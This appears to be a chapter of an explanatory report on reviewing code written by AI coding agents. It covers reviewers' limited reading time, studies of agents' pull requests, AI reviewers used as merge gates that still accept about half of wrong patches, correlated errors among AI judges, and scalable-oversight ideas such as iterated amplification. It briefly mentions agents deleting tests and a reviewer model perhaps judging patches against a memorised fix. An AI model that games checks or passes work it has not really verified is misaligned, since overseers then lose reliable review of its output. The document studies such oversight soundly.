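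In everyday work, agents don't seem to delete tests very often. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares 114,134 merged pull requests in Java projects. Those involving agents added tests more often than those by people alone, and changed or deleted existing tests less often. But reviewers may have rejected the worst cases before they were merged. Sometimes a test does have to change, for example when the team adds a currency to the shop's price records. Someone other than the building agent should make that change separately, before the agent's work is tested against the new version.

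## How much can human reviewers check, and where should they look?

Someone usually reads the changes before accepting them, even when the merged program passes every test. People read far more slowly than agents write, so a team has to decide what the review is for and which code needs it most.

### What review is for

Besides finding bugs, reviewers question the design, learn how the code works, and take on some responsibility for the changes they approve. A reviewer of the shop's upload code could have asked why it wrote to the database directly instead of calling the update function. The answer might have exposed the stale price, and the reviewer would have learned how uploads work.

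*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. About half of the human reviewers' opening comments suggested making the code clearer or better organised without fixing a defect. When people reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their comments asked for an explanation, such as why a change removed a test credential. Another 4% to 6% shared knowledge about the project. Reviewers can also propose an exact replacement for a few lines of code, and only 616 of the 25,673 that people proposed fixed defects.

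*Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) adds that reviewers negotiate trade-offs, record the reasons for a decision, and decide together whether a change is good enough. Some of this is harder when an agent wrote the code. In Zhong and colleagues' data, only 17% of human comments on agent-written code asked for an explanation.

### How much one person can read

Suppose the shop's agents deliver 12 units a day of 250 lines each, or 3,000 lines. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour for three hours a day covers 900, leaving 2,100 unread. After a five-day week, the backlog is 10,500 lines, which would take the reviewer nearly 12 more days to read, and the shop would need four reviewers to keep up.

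These numbers are invented, but the reading speed matches an old rule of thumb. In 2006, SmartBear published a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco and recommended reading no more than 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, because reviewers found fewer faults beyond those limits. SmartBear sells review software, and its data cover code written by people. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement for code written by agents.

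Small changes are easier to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a change's size and its spread across files affected both the reviewer's load and the faults found. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, reported in 2025 that AI use was associated with better product performance and less friction in teams that worked in small batches. That finding comes from a survey, so it may only reflect that well-run teams both work in small batches and use AI well.

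But small units don't reduce the total amount of code to review. If the shop's agents delivered their 3,000 lines a day as 30 units of 100 lines, the reviewer could finish one in 20 minutes instead of 50 and send it back without delaying the others.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Many changes made by AI agents show no sign of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular GitHub repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents. People took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

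In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans', which doesn't suggest that they check agents' work less than their colleagues'. The researchers also had to count a change as unreviewed if a maintainer read it and merged it without writing anything. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's.

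In Agarwal and colleagues' own GitHub data, the share of agents' merged pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the human rate, about 14%, by early 2026. However, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, compared with an equivalent figure of 21.5% for human pull requests. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

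*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers merged pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, much as in early 2024. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. These rates count recorded reviews, which may be very shallow.

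Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with AI use and to 46% for the rest. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. If reviewers write the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, comments per line fall to about 35%. The figures are therefore consistent with reviewers doing roughly as much work as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. The match is loose, because the two measures cover somewhat different groups and a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting.

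Reviewing agents' code also takes slightly more discussion. Zhong and colleagues found that people went through about 2.0 rounds of comments when reviewing agents' code and 1.8 when reviewing other people's, a difference of 11.8%. Some of the extra rounds have little to do with code. In one exchange of 16 turns, the agent offered to move part of its change into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one.

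Agent code that passes review doesn't seem to be worse than human code that does. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs at similar or lower rates, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. But reviewers had already filtered both groups, and agents mostly got repetitive, well-structured tasks, so the comparison can't show how agents would do without review or on harder work.

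Reviewers turn down a lot of code that passes its tests. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions because it didn't do its main job, broke other code, or was of poor quality. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the maintainers would have declined to merge about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

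The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports the AI results relative to that figure. A request for revisions isn't a final rejection, and some of the AI changes may have needed only small corrections.

### How reviewers judge agents' changes

Two papers from October 2026 report on the same 239 practitioners from 31 countries. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers how they decide whether to approve a change. Each person answered matching questions about changes written by people and by AI:

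| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves and records any remaining uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Blocks approval until the uncertainty is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
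| Stops reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The respondents used different methods to check AI-written changes, but not more of them. They ran the code and inspected its tests earlier, and gave lower priority to writing feedback and judging the design. If they really review this way, checking whether agents' code works is taking time from the other purposes of review.

Developers may not review code the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label made no clear difference, but greater complexity made the developers more likely to accept incorrect changes. This is a better reason to keep units simple than any figure on reading speed.

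*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) is about the work that a contributor can push onto a reviewer. An agent can produce a tidy change with a fluent description in minutes, and the reviewer then has to work out what it is for and whether anyone has tested it. One respondent objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". About 78% of respondents said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

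Respondents mostly protected their time by setting conditions, and few rejected AI-written changes outright. About 65% were more likely to postpone or skip a change with a vague, generic description. Half said the same of a very large, undivided change, and of one that altered behaviour without adding tests.

The gap between human and AI authors was largest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. If the automated tests passed, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept a person's refactoring without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept an AI's. That caution makes sense, because passing tests are weak evidence that nothing else has changed. The gap may be exaggerated, since the question about AI always came second and mentioned a human explanation.

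To look for explanations, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 online articles and Reddit threads by practitioners. They had AI models label a sample of 3,100 and built, largely by hand, a theory of 26 factors and 67 links between them. In this theory, a heavy workload makes reviewers skim, and polished-looking code makes them less careful. They also struggle to judge code when nobody can tell them what its author intended. Shallow reading leaves them understanding the program less well, which makes the next review harder.

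This theory about opinions is untested. Early adopters and companies selling tools write a disproportionate share of such material, and AI may have written some of it. But the loop is plausible and would matter even for a team whose review currently works well.

### Where to look first

If reviewers can read only 900 of 3,000 lines, they should choose which lines to read before code builds up waiting for review. No study has tested a complete routine for this, but each of the following steps has some support.

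Reviewers should check the specification and the interfaces first, before any agent writes the code behind them. The record format and stubs for the shop's price import might be 50 lines and take ten minutes to read, and a mistake there would affect every unit. Similarly, 38% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents would make newcomers who submit AI-written changes discuss the problem before sending any code. Most of the evidence for checking interfaces first is indirect, though. Chacón Sartori's agents did far better when they had full descriptions of the shared data, but nobody has measured how much approving an interface first reduces the amount of code reviewers must read later.

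Next, the team should rank units by how much harm a fault would do and how easily someone could undo it. An import that overwrites prices ranks above an exporter that puts a column in the wrong place. Reviewers in the survey already think this way: 73.6% would probably accept an AI's low-risk cleanup without further explanation, compared with 5.4% for code that affects security. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample also argued that delivery is faster when only important changes need human approval than when every change does. The ranking can be wrong. The shop's cache looked like a harmless speed improvement but changed how other code got its data, so any unit that does this should move up the list.

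Within each unit, the reviewer should start with code at the boundaries and changes to shared state. Suppose these make up 60 of each unit's 250 lines. The 12 units then contain 720 such lines, which take 2 hours and 24 minutes to read, and the reviewer has time for 180 more. A reviewer who picked 900 lines at random would see only 216 of the 720 on average.

The best evidence for this order is that most of the breaks Lyu and colleagues could trace came from edits to code that every input passes through. The shop's stale price can be seen in a few lines, but only by someone who reads the cache and the upload together. A reviewer who approves each pull request separately could miss it both times, so it helps to give neighbouring units to the same person.

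Each unit should also come with evidence of testing. About 81% of survey respondents said that test evidence beyond "it works for me" strongly affected whether they took a newcomer's AI-written change seriously. Many wanted evidence suited to the change, such as a plan for undoing a database change or measurements for a claimed speed improvement. For the price import, the evidence could be a log showing a failed upload and unchanged prices afterwards. A script should save the log, because reviewers would also have to check an agent's summary of its own tests. Even a genuine log can mislead if the tests were too narrow, as they were for the Solidity compiler in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

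A limit on units awaiting review stops the backlog from growing. Without one, the shop's queue grows by more than eight units a day. With a limit of four, the agents soon have to pause, and delivery falls to the 3.6 units a day that the reviewer can read in full. If the reviewer reads only 75 lines of each unit, all 12 can go through. With a limit, the team has to choose openly between slower delivery and partial review, when it might otherwise start approving units just to clear the queue. In the survey, 17.5% of the 171 usable suggestions for team rules involved controls on volume, such as a cap on how many AI-written pull requests one contributor can have open. This support comes from experience, since nobody has compared teams with and without a cap.

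Finally, every unit needs a responsible person who can explain it, and just naming someone may not help much. For AI-written changes, 33.9% of respondents wanted a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change", while only 12.6% wanted a named owner for later maintenance. About half as many respondents wanted such a statement for human-written changes.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether such statements are true. Under their scheme for AI companies, auditors choose a piece of work at short notice and question the people responsible, who have to answer without help from AI. If nobody can explain an important part, any release that depends on it has to wait. A sample is enough to reveal a widespread problem. If people don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have about a 99% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.75^17). If they don't understand 5%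 of it, the same chance requires 90 audits.

No company has tried the scheme yet. A small team could borrow the idea by picking one merged unit a week and asking its owner to explain it. If a quarter of the units would fail this check, the team has a 90% chance of finding a failing one within nine weeks.

### Should people stop reading most code?

Some people at the leading AI companies have already more or less stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. These are the companies' own figures, and two of the three sell coding agents as a main product. But reviewers would have a lot to read even if the share were much lower.

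The best argument for no longer reading most code is that reviewers' time does more good when spent checking behaviour. A reviewer reads a change once, while a good test runs again after every later change. Reading is also a poor way to find faults in code that looks right. The random test described earlier, by contrast, finds the shop's stale price without anyone thinking of the sequence that exposes it.

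Some projects are too large for people to realistically read all the code. At 900 lines a day, one person would need about 595 working days to read the 535,496 lines of Bun's old version. Sumner's team relied mainly on tests and agent reviewers to check the translation, and the 19 faults that appeared afterwards were few for a program of that size.

Tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. Bun's old version and test suite defined most of that behaviour in advance, but new software has neither. Some wrong code passes even tests written by people, as the stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified showed. METR's maintainers objected to code quality as well as behaviour, and duplicated or tangled code can pass every test and cause problems only when someone needs to change it.

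If people don't read the code that agents write, they may not understand the program when it fails. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. Those experiments tested people who were learning something new, and nobody has published a study of how an experienced team fares after a year without reading its agents' code.

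The reply is a good reason to read some of the code, but not all of it. Even Bodkin and colleagues, who ask for people who can explain the design, the main choices and how the implementation behaves, accept that companies may replace line-by-line review with other ways of reaching that understanding. How much a team can safely leave unread depends on what its tests cover and how much harm a fault would do. The shop could probably leave its five exporters unread, since they change no prices, each has its own test, and staff can re-export a bad file. There is more reason to read the cache and upload code, because neither unit's tests covered the rule that connected them, and customers had already seen the wrong price.

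## Can AI reviewers take over the checking?

An AI reviewer could read all 3,000 lines that the shop's agents deliver each day for a few cents per change, while a person has time to read 900. Whether this frees the person from checking depends on how often the AI reviewer approves incorrect code.

### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer is a model instructed to look for faults in a proposed change. A simple one gets only the changed lines and perhaps a description of the task. An agent reviewer also gets a copy of the repository, so it can open other files, run the program and write its own tests. Either kind may return comments on particular lines, a corrected version of the code, or a pass or fail verdict. If a change can't merge without a pass, the reviewer acts as a *gate*.

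A gate's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong changes it lets through, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of correct changes it rejects. Neither number means much alone, since a gate that rejected everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero.

### Ninety patches, 810 reviews

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues measured both rates on 90 patches that agents had written for Django issues in SWE-bench Verified. All 90 passed the benchmark's original tests, but the researchers classed 35 as correct and 55 as wrong. Nearly all of the 55 were classed as wrong because they failed the stronger SWE-ABS tests.

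Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting for how much work a model does before it answers. Each reviewer got the issue text and the whole Django repository with the patch applied. It could run commands and write tests, but it had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the tests used to label the patches. It was told to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, not for style.

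| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
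| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

At every effort level, each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, though the difference for Sonnet was less certain. Almost all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort, while Sonnet's came mostly between medium and high. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without producing any reasoning first, and six of those were wrong. Only the Opus part of the study was preregistered, with its hypotheses and analysis plan published in advance.

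The 45% false acceptance rate for Opus at high effort may be too high, because the 55 wrong patches include the 32 disputed ones, whose failing tests may check something the issue didn't require. Opus accepted 17 of those 32 and 8 of the other 23, so its rate without the disputed patches would be about 35%. With only 23 wrong patches left, the benefit of more effort is no longer statistically significant for any model.

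Django is also a public project whose fixes the models may have seen in training. Given only the issue text, Opus reproduced about two-thirds of the changed lines in the official fixes, not counting lines that appeared in the issue. Yet at high effort, it accepted more of the wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix (57%) than when it could recall only part (31%). It may have compared patches with the fix it remembered instead of checking what they did, but issues with well-known fixes may also be harder to review. Either way, the rates could differ for a company's private code.

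Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that puts every change through this kind of gate, and Zhang is part of the same project. They found that no setting was a strong gate, a result unfavorable to the product.

The comments contained more information than the verdicts. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer's comments named the defect that made it wrong. Opus at high effort named the defect in 36 of the 55 wrong patches but accepted 14 of those 36. AI models also matched the comments to the defects, and no person checked the matches, but the result suggests that a team should read the comments on changes that pass.

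### What a gate buys

By Shen and colleagues' count, the stronger tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original ones. Suppose 1,000 such patches arrive at a gate that runs Opus at high effort:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 833 | 167 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 785 | 76 | 861 |
| Rejected | 48 | 91 | 139 |

If a share w of incoming patches is wrong, and the gate has a false acceptance rate f and a false alarm rate a, then the share of accepted patches that are correct is (1 − w)(1 − a) / ((1 − w)(1 − a) + wf). Here this is 91.2%, compared with 83.3% without a gate.

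The gate roughly halves the share of wrong patches, from 16.7% to 8.8%. If the shop's 12 units a day had the same error rates, two would be wrong and about one of those would get through. A rejection is more informative than a pass, because about two-thirds of rejected patches are wrong.

The share of accepted patches that are correct depends heavily on the quality of the incoming ones. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, only 67.5% of the accepted ones would be correct. A gate is therefore a poor substitute for good tests earlier in the process.

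### Adding a second reviewer

A team could require two reviewers to accept each patch. If each has a false acceptance rate of 0.45 and their errors are independent, both accept a wrong patch with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. In the example above, about 34 wrong patches would get through instead of 76, and about 96% of the accepted patches would be correct. However, the team would also reject 92 correct patches instead of 48. If both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, the false acceptance rate stays at 0.45.

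Shen and colleagues' data fall between these extremes. Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort both accepted the same 21 of the 55 wrong patches (38%), compared with the 24% expected if their errors were independent. Haiku caught only five of the 26 wrong patches that Opus accepted. With 16.7% of incoming patches wrong, adding Haiku would raise the correct share of accepted patches from 90.9% to 92% at most. Some of the overlap may come from disputed labels, since two good reviewers would both accept a correct patch that had been labeled wrong.

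Running the same model twice may help even less. Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort and did not change its verdict on any of them.

Larger panels have the same problem. Outside code review, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine AI judges provided only as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated the equivalent number at 3.5 for a different panel of ten judges, and using different model families didn't remove the shared errors.

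### Why a different model isn't enough

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of five functions. Each bug broke a convention from a specialised field, and the code gave little or no sign of that convention. Four reviewing tools, based on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each reviewed every function five times without a specification.

All four AI reviewers missed the bug in a medical function every time. The function should have rejected records that listed an external cause, such as an accident, as the main diagnosis instead of the resulting injury. In an aviation function, Zietsman had swapped the fuel reserve numbers for jets and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap in all five runs, while Claude's reviews described the swapped numbers as the official rules in all five.

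Tests based on the written rules caught all five bugs, though the comparison favours the tests because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. Even so, the medical case shows that changing the reviewer's model can fail when adding one sentence to the specification would have helped. The same applies to any rule known only within one company.

A different model can still be useful. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude. Two fresh Claude sessions found 42.7% of the errors between them, while a Claude session paired with a GPT-5.4 session found 56.7%. But two GPT-5.4 sessions did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and Song scored the reviews with an automatic matching method that nobody had checked by hand.

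A reviewer's ability matters a lot if the reviewer can rewrite the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A second model then read each solution, without running it, and returned either the same program or a corrected one. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
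|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review helped GPT-5.5 greatly, but Claude working alone did slightly better than the pair, at about half the cost. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three that had failed but broke 13 that had passed. A reviewer should therefore report faults without changing the code, or at least rerun the tests after every correction. Xiang and colleagues' reviewers could not rerun the tests.

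Giving AI reviewers different evidence seems to help more than using different models. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which different models voted on risky proposals. The models approved 62.9% of the proposals when all read the same evidence, while a set-up with independent sources approved 22.9%. For software, an independent source could be the output of the reference program, or tests that another agent wrote from the specification without seeing the code.

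When public projects use AI to review pull requests written by AI agents, the same product often does both. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The reviewer was the same product as the author in 208,145 cases and a different one in 45,269, with some pull requests in both groups. Copilot reviewed most of the Copilot pull requests in this set, while other products did almost all the AI reviews of Claude Code's.

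These numbers describe who reviews whom, but nobody checked whether the reviews were right. Two products may also run the same model. Still, self-review is some cause for concern. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites research in which models acting as judges preferred their own answers. The preference was often correct, because models that write better answers also tend to be better judges, but it did harm when their own answers were wrong.

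### A million pull requests

Controlled experiments can't show how AI review changes the work of a whole project. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects, from before and after each project's first AI reviewer.

The researchers grouped the projects by how they had adopted AI review. About 46% adopted it gradually, and 32% made little use of AI until they moved quickly to agent reviewers. In both groups, reviews started by an agent reached a decision faster than reviews by people alone. The remaining 22% had started early with simpler AI reviewers, which only comment on the text of a change, and agents did not significantly speed up reviews in those projects.

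No pattern of human and AI review beat human-only review on both speed and quality. *Quality* here means the absence of six warning signs in the review process:

- The decision took more than two days.
- One reviewer handled at least half of the author's pull requests.
- The change was longer than 500 lines.
- It went through more than three rounds of requested changes.
- The description was empty or lacked a link to the background.
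- Nobody except the author took part.

None of these signs measures defects in the code. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of human-only reviews and 78% to 94% of those involving AI, depending on the group of projects and the pattern of review. Most of the gap comes from the second sign, which appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and an average of 53% of reviews with agents. A project that runs one bot on every pull request shows this sign almost by definition. The gap therefore isn't evidence that more defects got through, though relying on one bot could be a problem if it consistently misses certain kinds of bugs.

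The gain in speed also needs careful interpretation. Zhong and colleagues measured days per thousand changed lines, and agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, which can make their reviews look faster. People may also have been checking less. In most of the reviews that an agent began, it inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then added one short comment. After one such summary of a bug fix, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the fix.

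### What developers do with the comments

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 AI review comments in 341 Python repositories. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

The share of comments resolved doesn't measure a reviewer's accuracy. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's resolved comments were about documentation or a different way to write the code. Developers also acted more often on comments that included a ready-made code change (75.5%) than on others (64.6%), so the rate depends partly on how easy a comment is to act on. Developers may also resolve a useless comment or leave a correct one unresolved. In a sample of 470 discussions of unresolved comments, developers had accepted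 the suggestion in 114.

When developers rejected a comment, the most common reason was that they had written the code that way on purpose (112 discussions). One agent flagged an alert for taking too long to disappear, and the developer replied that it was supposed to stay until the page next loaded. In 67 discussions, the comment was wrong. A better model might make fewer incorrect comments, but it can't account for a deliberate choice that nobody wrote down.

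### The unit or the whole program?

Like a human reviewer, an AI reviewer has to see both the upload and the cache to find the shop's stale price.

Adding more code to the prompt can make an AI reviewer worse. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), AI reviewers did worse each time the researchers added fixed context to the changed lines, first from the surrounding files and then from the tests. One possible reason, from an error analysis in *AACR-Bench* (2026), is that code selected automatically by a search tool was often unrelated to the change, which left the reviewer no better off than with the changed lines alone. Agents that looked up code as they needed it had an advantage.

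Access to the rest of the code probably matters more as a program grows. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that review comments pointed to existing code more often in mid-sized repositories than in small ones.

The reviewer should therefore start from the unit's changes and its brief, with the whole repository available to search and run. After the merge, a reviewer should separately check the combined program against the rules that cross unit boundaries. Shen and colleagues' reviewers had the whole repository but judged one patch at a time, so their results don't measure how well an agent would do this second check. The BulkPR-Bench results are discouraging, since agents choosing which pull requests to merge picked an unsafe combination in most runs.

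### Which checks to hand over

Looking for faults is the easiest part to delegate, because someone can check what the reviewer finds. Of the 232 rejections in Shen and colleagues' experiment, 216 came with a reproduction, such as an input and the wrong output it caused. A script can rerun the reproduction, and the team can add it to the permanent tests once someone has confirmed the expected result against the specification. Even rejections of correct patches could be useful, since 18 of the 27 pointed to a real defect that the official fix also had.

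A pass from an AI reviewer is much weaker evidence. It may well be enough, together with passing tests, for low-risk units such as the shop's exporters. For code that changes prices, a person should still decide whether to accept it, using the reviewer's comments to choose where to look.

The team also can't hand an AI reviewer decisions about what the program should do, such as whether an upload may overwrite a discount. The reviewer can check the code against a decision only after someone has written it down.

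## Does checking the parts show that the whole is sound?

The shop's reviewer reads 900 of the 3,000 lines that arrive each day and has to trust the rest. Researchers who study how people could oversee very capable AI face a harder version of this problem, because some of the AI's work would be too large or difficult for anyone to judge as a whole. They hope a person could still supervise it by checking small pieces.

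### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train an AI on tasks that no person can do or judge unaided, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A person splits the question into easier ones, for example which design would cost less and which would serve more people. Copies of the current AI answer these, and the person combines their answers into one. The AI then trains on the combined answers until it can give them directly. In the next round, the improved AI answers the smaller questions, so the person can take on harder tasks.

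At the start, the AI's answers are random, and the person can answer only questions that need no help. The AI learns to copy the person's answers, the person uses its help to answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the final AI does roughly what an enormous team of copies of the person would do, although the person only split questions and combined answers. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person does both.

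Christiano and colleagues trained an AI on five small tasks by splitting questions into easier ones, with a simple program doing the splitting in place of a person. In one task, the AI worked out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. Twenty shuffles are ten shuffles followed by ten more, so the program could split each question into two easier ones. The AI learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers. Training on the right answers took tens of millions of examples, while learning how to split the questions took between 6,000 and 24,000.

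The method depends on a person being able to coordinate several copies of the AI to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a program that splits shuffles doesn't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. Mistakes also carried over from one level to the next. Combined answers were slightly less accurate than the answers they were built from, because each combined answer depended on several earlier ones being right.

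### Programming in ten-minute turns

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people or AIs can solve hard problems by dividing them into pieces that can each be solved without knowing the whole problem. Ought, a research organisation, tried a version of this with programmers from September to November 2018. Each programmer spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work.

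The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Ought estimated that one volunteer working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, so lack of time probably wasn't the main problem, though some puzzles got far more turns than others.

The longest chain had 41 players. One line of its program was wrong, and the mistake was still there on the last turn because ten minutes wasn't long enough to find it in a program that size. On some other puzzles, players used their whole turn reading the notes. One player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which doesn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle.

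This is only weak evidence against factored cognition. The players had little practice working this way, and Ought didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. The players also took turns on one shared document, whereas amplification divides a question into parts with separate answers.

### When the parts do add up

Checking the parts is enough if someone proves that each unit meets its interface contract and that the contracts fit together. This is *formal verification*, proving that code meets its specification for every permitted input, usually with a computer checking the proof. Contract tests check only a few examples.

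Suppose the shop's import has to recognise product codes that aren't yet in the shop's list. It could use two small functions, `sort` and `find`:

```python
def sort(codes):
    # Requires: nothing
    # Promises: the same codes, in ascending order
    ...

def find(codes, x):
    # Requires: codes are in ascending order
    # Promises: returns None only if x isn't in codes
    ...

def is_new(codes, x):
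    return find(sort(codes), x) is None
```

`is_new` must return `True` only if `x` isn't in the shop's list. The proof that it does uses only the contracts of `sort` and `find`. `sort` puts the codes in ascending order, as `find` requires. If `find` then returns `None`, `x` isn't in the sorted list. The sorted list has the same codes as the original, so `x` isn't in the original either. The proof doesn't depend on the code inside `sort` or `find`, so an agent can replace either with a faster version that meets the same contract.

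`find` needs a sorted list because it compares `x` with the middle code and discards the half that can't contain `x`. The website of Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs, has a proof for a similar search, whose theorem also requires a sorted list. If an agent leaves out `sort` and the program calls `find([30, 10, 20], 30)`, the function compares 30 with the 10 in the middle, discards everything to the left and reports that 30 is missing. `find` would still pass its own tests, but the proof of `is_new` would fail because nothing guarantees that the codes are in order.

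The same reasoning works for any number of units if someone can number them so that each one uses only units with lower numbers. Unit 1 relies on no other unit, so its own proof is enough to show that it meets its contract. If units 1 to k − 1 meet their contracts, the proof of unit k applies, and unit k meets its contract. Repeating this step up to the last unit, which is the whole program, shows that the program meets its contract. The small chances of error that compounded over twenty units don't arise here, as long as the contracts and the proof checker are right.

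This argument fails when the parts' assumptions are circular. Suppose a cache must return correct prices only if the database is correct, and a recovery tool must restore correct prices to the database only if the cache is correct. If the price of tea should be 80 but the cache and database both hold 100, the cache and the recovery tool still meet their requirements.

A contract could also have prevented the shop's stale price. It would require every stored copy of a price to match the database, and every function that changes a price to keep this true. A proof that `bulk_update` does so would fail on the merged code, because the function leaves old copies in the cache. But the agent wrote `bulk_update` before the contract existed, and a proof against the old code would have succeeded. A team therefore has to recheck its proofs after each merge, as it reruns its tests.

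### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read in a day, but the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

Lean's *kernel*, a small part of the program, checks every step of a proof. A later theorem can rely on an earlier one's statement without anyone rereading its proof, much as `is_new` relies on the contract of `sort`. People therefore only had to examine what the final theorem means and whether the checking was reliable.

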